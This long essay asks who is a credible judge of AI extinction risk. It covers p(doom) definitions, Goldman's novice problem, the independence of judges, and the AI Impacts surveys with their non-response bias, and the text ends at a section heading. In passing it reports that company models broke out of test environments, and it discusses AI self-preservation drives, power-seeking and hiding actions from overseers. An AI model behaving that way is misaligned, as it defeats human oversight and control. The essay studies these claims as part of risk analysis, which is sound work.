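# Who counts as a credible judge of AI risk: expertise, independence and circular standards

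## What the dispute is about, and what a layperson can check

Some scientists, executives and writers think artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a disaster close to it. Others think the idea is baseless. Few people can settle the question themselves, so most have to decide whom to believe, and there is a second dispute about who is credible. Concerned judges, who think an AI catastrophe has a substantial probability, and unconcerned judges, who think the probability is very small, each argue that the other side's experts deserve no trust. Proposed judges range from the researchers who build AI systems to people with no connection to the field, and some writers think nobody's estimate is worth having.

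### The argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and gave his reasons in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. As Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Over the summer both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

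Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior people at the companies are generally more concerned. Hubinger also described the risk from existing models as low, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would cause extinction.

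Critics answered that the two companies were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading firms. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory has an obvious weakness, as Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out, because talk of extinction encourages politicians to pause AI development just when the companies need growth. The same article does find a motive for the individuals, who could get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

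Other objections concerned knowledge rather than money. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called Coxon a junior researcher and complained that people generally assume the makers of a technology must know best. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon exaggerated how soon the danger would come but found much of his account plausible. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also cites Marcus's point that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. A virologist, for example, may be a better judge of whether an engineered virus could kill everyone than the engineer who trained the model. Reporters at Axios, however, wrote that dozens of people inside the companies, who see models the public does not, had sounded more and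 more frightened for months. The reporters also conceded that outsiders cannot validate the warnings.

### What a p(doom) measures

Hubinger's figure is an example of a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term doesn't specify what counts as doom, by when, or on what conditions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists readings such as that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies soon after artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives, assuming it does. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes an AI takeover, which people could survive, from human extinction, and both from extinction through a takeover.

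Because of these differences, two figures can't be compared directly. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and another gives a 30% chance that AI causes some great catastrophe by 2100. The second event includes the first, so it must be at least as likely, and the two people may agree about everything. The figures would prove a disagreement only if the narrower event had the higher one, such as 30% for the narrow event and 5% for the wide one. Figures can also differ because one is conditional. The chance of doom through superintelligence equals the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of doom if someone does. A person who says "50%, given superintelligence" and thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving in the period therefore has an unconditional figure of 10%.

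Converting a risk estimate to a new deadline requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. A risk of 10% per decade, continued at the same rate from 2026 to 2100, comes to about 54%. But Hubinger's worry is about the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and that danger might be over by 2036 or might hardly have begun. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who expect today's language models to fall short of general intelligence, and expect whatever does reach it to be hard to align. Their estimate can be high for 2100 and low for 2030. The economist Tim Harford cites forecasts made by AI systems for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which put the chance of AI causing roughly a billion deaths at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

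Press coverage in September often lost these distinctions. The Irish Times reported a more than 10% chance that all humans would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. That forecast combines Hubinger's probability, which covers ten years, with a deadline from Coxon, who gave no probability. Axios presented Hubinger's position as one that leading figures had echoed for years. It cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, who put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The three men may well agree, but we can't tell from these numbers, because Amodei's outcome is much broader than Hubinger's and neither of the older estimates has a date. Axios added that people inside a laboratory can use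 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty, whereas a member of the public hears something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

### The judges

Most proposals for whom to believe favor one of a few groups. AI researchers build or study AI systems, and surveys usually identify them by their publications at the main conferences. AI risk specialists work mainly on how AI could cause a catastrophe or how to prevent one. Superforecasters have been unusually accurate on past questions with known answers. The idea comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, who insisted that a forecast specify a measurable outcome and a date. Some people would rather hear from those with no stake in the answer, whatever their field. But Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed by The Irish Times, thinks the estimates differ so widely because everyone is clueless. The groups overlap. Hubinger, for example, is both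 a risk specialist and an AI researcher, and he is paid by an AI developer.

Two social movements, the rationalists and effective altruism, come up constantly in the argument. The rationalists, a community founded by the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, aim to overcome their biases, think more clearly and debate more openly. Effective altruism is an adjacent movement that tries to apply similar principles to charity. The journalist Jesse Singal describes both in these terms in *Will AI Kill You?*, and warns that he donates to effective altruist causes and may be biased. He reports that people concerned with AI safety come disproportionately from these circles, which are centred in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic of the concerned judges, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

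The movements matter to the dispute because they were discussing superintelligence long before any AI system made it look near. Newport, a computer scientist who is unconcerned about AI risk, writes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that the release of ChatGPT led many rationalists to switch from asking what would happen if superintelligence came to asking what would happen when it did. Newport infers that alarm from the heads of AI companies may reflect the habits of this community rather than new evidence. A sympathetic reader can take the same history as a sign of foresight.

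### Goldman's problem

In a 2022 survey, experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.1% to 100%, and the writer Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this kind of difficulty the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which of them, if either, deserves more trust. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, but a novice has no answers of his own, or none that he relies on. He is like a juror who did not see the crime and must choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees, and Goldman asks whether similar checks exist for intellectual experts.

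He distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. In the weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly, even if his conclusions are wrong. Both camps in the AI dispute contain experts of the weaker kind. A layperson would like to know whether anyone is an expert on AI catastrophe in the strong sense, so the checks have to detect that kind of expertise.

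Goldman lists five sources of evidence, starting with the arguments the experts offer. Most of their premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no reply, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better, though a fluent speaker can fake it. A debate about a disaster that has never happened can go on indefinitely, because each side can always find another reply about machines that nobody has built.

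The next source of evidence is agreement from other experts. Numbers alone prove little, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add nothing to his own word. A second expert's agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Nobody can yet observe whether this holds among experts who are concerned or unconcerned about AI risk, because no outcome has shown either group to be right.

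The third source is appraisal by third parties, including degrees and professional posts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental. No certifier has ever passed a test of predicting an unprecedented disaster. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence of skill with today's systems, but a post at an AI risk institute may partly reflect agreement with the institute. Treating such a post as a credential risks a circular standard, which is a test that a judge can pass or fail only by holding a particular view on the question at issue.

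Evidence of interests and biases is often easier for a novice to obtain. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. He also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for instance when its members overstate their findings to attract funding, which outsiders will find hard to detect. In the AI case, a layperson can see that Jensen Huang has reason to play down the danger, because his company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, and that a researcher whose income depends on public worry has reason to exaggerate it. But the layperson cannot measure how much either motive has distorted a judgment, because there has been neither a catastrophe nor a safe arrival of superintelligence to check the judgments against.

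Goldman thinks the last of the five sources, the expert's past record, may be the best, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be open to anyone at another. Ordinary people in 2001 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will know. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right has shown her expertise to people who understand none of her methods, and people she trains or vouches for inherit some of her credibility. A correct forecast of human extinction could not earn anyone this credibility, since nobody would be left to check it. Survival would be weak evidence too. If one judge puts the risk for the coming decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives the decade, the evidence favours the second judge by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, which would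 hardly change a neutral observer's view.

Track records on related questions do exist. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists doubts about AI progress that Pinker, a psychologist who is unconcerned about AI risk, expressed from 2019 onwards and that later models proved wrong. A layperson can check a record of that kind. But the two camps also disagree about whether someone who is right about what AI can do is more likely to be right about whether it will kill people.

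### Three kinds of independence

Both sides say they want independent judges, but they use "independent" to mean different things. Freedom from interest means that a judge gains or loses nothing by the verdict, like a house surveyor on a flat fee and unlike an estate agent who earns a commission on the sale. Separateness of judgment means that a judge does not share the other judges' errors. If three passers-by give the same time but all set their watches by the same slow station clock, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single answer. Dispute-independence means that the reasons for trusting or distrusting a judge do not depend on the answer to the disputed question. If two friends disagree about which road leads to the station, "you got lost here twice last year" is an acceptable reason for distrust, but "you must have no sense of direction, since you want to turn left" is not,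 because it assumes that left is wrong.

Coxon's case shows that the three are only loosely connected. According to his account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of his shares there, and he argued that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. He is still only partly free of interest, because he holds equity in OpenAI and may profit from his new fame. Giving up the shares also did not make his judgment any more separate, since he formed it among colleagues who share it. A layperson who counts Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as three witnesses needs some reason to think that each would have noticed if the others were mistaken. As for dispute-independence, someone on either side could accept Coxon's mere four months at Anthropic as a reason to doubt him, but a critic who dismisses him because only a crank could fear extinction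 is assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

Huang has an enormous interest in the verdict, but his judgment is separate from the rationalists' because he did not take his opinion from them. A listener who trusts him only because he refuses to panic has no dispute-independent reason to do so. A retired teacher who owns no shares and knows the subject only from Yudkowsky and Soares's book is free from interest, but her agreement with them adds nothing to their case. A friend who recommends her because she "understands the danger" has chosen her for her conclusion. An engineer who has a large holding in an AI company and picked up all his views at the office is neither free from interest nor separate. A layperson could still have a dispute-independent reason to listen to him, for example that he correctly predicted the abilities of the last four models.

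## The case for asking AI researchers

Insiders who warn the public are self-selected. After Coxon resigned, the non-profit organisation Palisade Research published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that people with something to say were the most likely to agree. Someone with the opposite aim could probably find twelve engineers who aren't worried. Asking AI researchers as a body can avoid this problem, because it involves listing the people who build and study AI systems and asking them all the same questions.

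AI researchers know how to train the systems, where the systems fail and how fast they have improved. Outsiders mostly learn these things from them. Publication record is also a fair way to choose judges, because conference reviewers assess whether a method is new and works, regardless of whether its inventor fears extinction from AI. Both sides of the debate can therefore agree on a list of judges before knowing the judges' views, which makes publication record a dispute-independent standard.

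How respondents are chosen can greatly affect a survey's results. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question about extinction that a 2023 survey had put to AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons for the gap. The first is that the audience was self-selected, and others include a small change of wording and the two years between the surveys.

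People on both sides of the debate about AI risk cite researchers' opinions, so there is reason to ask researchers what they think, even for someone who doubts they can predict the future. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article headed "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Katja Grace, who runs the best-known survey of the field, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that if nobody who worked in AI were worried, the public would have strong reason to feel reassured. People can find out whether any researchers are worried without trusting their exact numbers.

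### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Grace's survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which she led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. The 2023 round was the largest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They wrote to everyone whose address they could find, and 18,459 of the addresses worked.

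The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a trial, researchers offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than those offered nothing, so the team offered everyone $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The team also sent at least four reminders. 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

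Every respondent had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was given a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause this, 10% for the chance that it would result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

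All these figures cover human disempowerment as well as extinction. In January 2024, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents' written comments suggest it may be a small part.

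The team collected answers for the 2024 round that December but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited authors from the same six venues at 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task |
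|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

Researchers became only a little more concerned between 2023 and 2024, although their median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, the share who answered 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. The mean answer to the first version rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2024, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or higher.

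Asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace than the current one and 34% a slower one, so as a group they were not calling for a halt. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. An unconcerned reader can fairly quote that figure next to the 5%.

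No later survey has repeated these questions on a similar scale. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term. A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk. But "catastrophe" in that study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result is weak evidence about extinction.

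### A rival survey

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and their results seem at first to contradict Grace. Only 3% named existential risk in response to an open question about what worried people most, according to Portfolio. Critics of those concerned about AI risk can cite this as a sign that researchers hardly think about the subject.

The two results are compatible, because a person can put a 5% chance on a disaster and still worry more about something more likely. In the 2024 round of Grace's survey, for example, 83% of respondents said that AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. An open question also picks up only what comes to mind unprompted, while a question that mentions extinction makes everyone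 consider it. O'Donovan's question is therefore better for learning what researchers think about from day to day, but it doesn't measure what probability they would give to extinction.

Grace makes a fairly strong case for her own survey's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, compared with her 15%, and excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She also found no description in their paper of any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and no transparent explanation of how they chose whom to invite. She is comparing a competitor's work with her own, but anyone can check the response rates.

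### The people who did not answer

With a response rate of 15%, 85% of the researchers invited did not answer. If concerned researchers are more likely to respond, the survey overstates concern even though the list of invitations was fair. This is called non-response bias. For example, if 1,000 of 3,000 invited researchers are concerned, and 20% of them respond compared with 10% of the others, each group gives 200 responses. Half of the respondents are then concerned, although the true share is one third. The overall response rate in this example is 13%, close to the real one, and the answers alone would not reveal the bias.

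A commenter called lilly raised this objection when AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She pointed out that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60% from the surveys they publish. Two computer science professors she knew had also given her the impression that their colleagues were less worried than the survey suggested. Another commenter asked her how large she thought the bias was. He calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% would represent only about 20% of the field. He thought such a large effect was implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and he pointed out that response rates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at most between groups such as industry and academia.

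Grace's October 2025 reply starts with the people who dropped out after opening the questionnaire. About 15% of those who opened it answered nothing, and extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were all the least concerned people in the sample, and the least concerned 5% of the remainder then skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. So any serious bias must have arisen earlier, when people decided whether to take part.

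To check for bias in who responded, the team compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also under-represented. But researchers in industry and academia gave the same median, 5%, and seniority made little difference to the answers. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so hearing from more of them would have raised the result.

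This comparison rules out only bias linked to characteristics the team could look up. Two professors with the same age and citation count can hold opposite views about extinction, and the one who finds the topic silly may be less likely to respond. Grace knows of a few people who avoided the survey for reasons related to their opinions. In 2024 she asked non-respondents why they had declined, and 2 of the 12 who replied objected to effects they expected the research to have, such as drawing attention away from other problems.

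Her best evidence comes from respondents with no strong interest in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", the median probability given to extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about the topic are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm. This evidence rebuts the charge that activists dominated the sample, but it doesn't fully rule out that scornful researchers stayed away, since their absence would raise the median among casual respondents too.

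In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share would be just under half, and the median for the whole field would fall below 5%. The team measured differences at least that large between some career groups, so the exact median is uncertain. But no plausible amount of non-response would make this a fringe opinion. Even if concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, about 41% of the field would give at least 5%, and 23% would give at least 10%.

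### Wording, and who asks

Grace and colleagues report the more awkward problem that forecasts changed with the wording of the question. They asked half of the respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and the other half how likely this was by certain dates. The first method put the 50% chance 17 years away and the second 34 years away. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap.

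Answers about extinction look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% however the question is worded. But the median was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction through AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. As before, this is probably because people answer in round numbers, so a small difference between groups can move the median from 5% to 10%. Of those asked about loss of control, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked about AI in general.

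Habit may also partly explain why the answers are steady. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that many people type 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". In a separate study, college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and above can hardly all stand for tiny numbers. That seems right about the higher answers, but a 5% from someone who has never thought about the question may still mean little more than that they won't rule extinction out.

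Who runs the survey also matters. AI Impacts is close to people who are concerned about AI risk and shares several of their funders. In 2022 Grace sent some of the invitations under the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. She tried various combinations of logos and saw no consistent effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. The team also published its questions and anonymised data, and registered its plan for the 2023 analysis in advance, which limits how far it could have distorted the answers.

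Surveys by other teams are a better check. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019, by a team that shared two members with their own 2016 survey. The 524 machine learning researchers in it gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, which is lower than Grace's figure. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That result is not directly comparable with Grace's, but a good many researchers in both the 2019 and 2022 surveys took the danger seriously.

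Any sample drawn from a publication list is biased by who chooses to enter and stay in the field. People who think AI has no promise rarely make a career of it, and people who think it is too dangerous to build may leave or never start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions that such a sample is likely to include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Optimism about AI's abilities can go with either more or less fear of it, so this bias could raise or lower the 5% figure.

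The list also misses many of the people who see the newest models. Leading companies publish less at these venues than they used to, and Grace's team thinks its 2024 sample under-represents their researchers. This could matter, because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive AI self-improvement than those at the leading companies. The study was based on interviews with 25 researchers in the summer of 2025. Weighting the answers can't correct the imbalance, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. Pew Research Center (2025) faced the same difficulty with its survey of 1,013 American AI experts and left the responses unweighted.

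### Building AI and foreseeing its effects

The most serious objection to relying on AI researchers is that building a technology and predicting what it will do to the world are different skills. This objection would apply even if every researcher had answered the survey. The engineers who developed the car engine had no special insight into suburbs or the politics of oil. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

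The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish kinds of expertise in a way that helps show how far the objection applies. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) and earlier work, they call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins acquired this over years among gravitational-wave physicists, and physicists who read his answers to technical questions could not pick him out as the outsider. Collins and Evans also describe referred expertise, which is skill from one field applied in another, as when a scientist who has run large projects in one discipline takes charge of a project in a different one.

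By these definitions, a researcher who has published a NeurIPS paper has contributory expertise in some part of machine learning. Most such researchers can offer only referred expertise on whether AI will cause human extinction. They may reason well about that question, but their publications don't show this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety and found that some may lack even interactional expertise in the arguments about catastrophe.

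Collins and Evans also discuss a case in which certified experts went wrong. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive fallout reached the hill farms of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists expected the contamination of sheep to pass within weeks, but it lasted for years, partly because caesium behaved differently in the local soil than their models assumed. The farmers understood the hills and the habits of their flocks, and the scientists made little use of this knowledge. The scientists were experts on radiation, but they mistakenly treated a question about sheep on a particular kind of land as though it were only about radiation.

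Few respondents to the survey had thought much about AI risk. That helps answer the charge that concerned people dominated the sample, but it also suggests that few respondents had a developed judgment on the subject. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction or a similar outcome, against 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the subject may reveal the danger, or people who are already worried may think about it more. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

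### Machines, institutions and the long run

Which experts are relevant depends on which part of the question is being asked. In an invented example, an AI researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build AI able to overpower humanity, a 25% chance that such an AI would have goals that conflict with ours, a 50% chance that companies and governments would then fail to stop it, and a 50% chance that humanity would never recover. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives a 5% chance of all four. Expertise in machine learning is relevant mainly to the first two numbers. The third depends on competition between firms, regulation and the behaviour of states, which a political scientist or an economist may know more about. A political scientist who agrees with the researcher about the AI and the chance of recovery, but thinks institutions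 would fail only 10% of the time, would get a total of 1%.

Marcus's complaint about insiders is a version of the same point, since an engineered virus would add a step that belongs to virologists.

In one respect, AI researchers have more authority than this division suggests. A chain of events can't be likelier than its least likely step. If researchers had good grounds for saying that the chance of machines ever matching people was one in a thousand, the chance of the whole chain could be no higher, whatever political scientists concluded about the later steps. So researchers' expertise could show that the risk is low, but it could not show that the risk is high, because that also depends on the later steps.

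The 2023 survey includes several questions that researchers are best placed to answer, and their answers to these deserve more weight than the extinction figure. The median respondent saw about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In the version they judged, AI systems that do nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Sixty-one percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents were less inclined to expect AI systems in 2043 to take actions to gain power, which much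 of the argument for extinction depends on, but they did not rule it out. These answers don't establish that the risk is high, but they also give no technical reason to dismiss a high risk.

Dividing the question among disciplines is difficult because its parts affect each other. Whether a government could stop a dangerous system depends on how quickly the system acts and how well it hides its actions, so a political scientist who knows nothing about AI can't estimate the chance of that well. She needs at least interactional expertise in machine learning, and an AI researcher needs the same in politics. Few people in either field have spent years among the other's specialists, as Collins did among physicists.

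The last step is even harder to assign to a group of experts. A forecast of human extinction competes with other views of the long-run future, such as that economic growth will continue much as before or that some other disaster will come first. Someone who wants to know whether the Bible is right about God would not consult only biblical scholars, who know the book well but may know little about rival views. By the same reasoning, a layperson should also hear from experts on humanity's future. Historians, economists and philosophers all have some claim to this expertise, but no conference or journal certifies it, and a list of experts would be much harder to agree on than a list of NeurIPS authors.

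## The case for asking specialists in AI risk

A judgment on a hard question is worth most when it comes from someone who has studied that question. Few of the AI researchers in Grace's survey had thought much about AI risk, whereas specialists work on little else. They study how a system could acquire goals its makers did not intend, whether tests would reveal those goals, and whether people could still stop the system after discovering them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most concerned judges, who points out that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

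Specialists also have a reason to learn about every part of the question, from machine learning to politics, while few other people need to know about both. Someone who has spent five years on AI risk will have met the common objections many times and will know the best replies. She is therefore, unlike the average NeurIPS author, an expert on AI catastrophe in Goldman's weaker sense.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

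Severin Field ran the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to find out how familiar AI experts are with the arguments about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people who had published a peer-reviewed paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year, and 111 took part. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the study.

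About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship. The published averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. The survey is therefore very weak evidence of what specialists in general believe, and is more useful as a test of what other AI experts know.

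Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from the literature on AI safety:

| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
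| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

These figures come from a vocabulary test, which is an imperfect measure of understanding. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, so knowing the phrase partly shows that a person has read his community's work. People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

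Respondents also said how far they agreed with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The most popular was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field gives the share who agreed as 78% in the abstract and 77% in the results. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares add up to about 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. These people think the danger deserves attention but that others exaggerate it, so the 78% can't be read as the share of AI experts who are themselves concerned about the risks.

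Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together, and describes two world views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own were also more likely to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that the risks are overstated. Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The division is not a sharp one, because Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough that many people could hold some beliefs from each set.

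The safety researchers also differed from the rest about timing. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18 on the statement that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, while the safety researchers averaged 1.86. Only 27% of all respondents thought existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Some of the unconcerned may therefore have thought the danger was remote, rather than that the arguments for it were bad. They may have changed their minds since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that AI systems have now performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade before forecasters expected it.

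### Why the less familiar are less concerned

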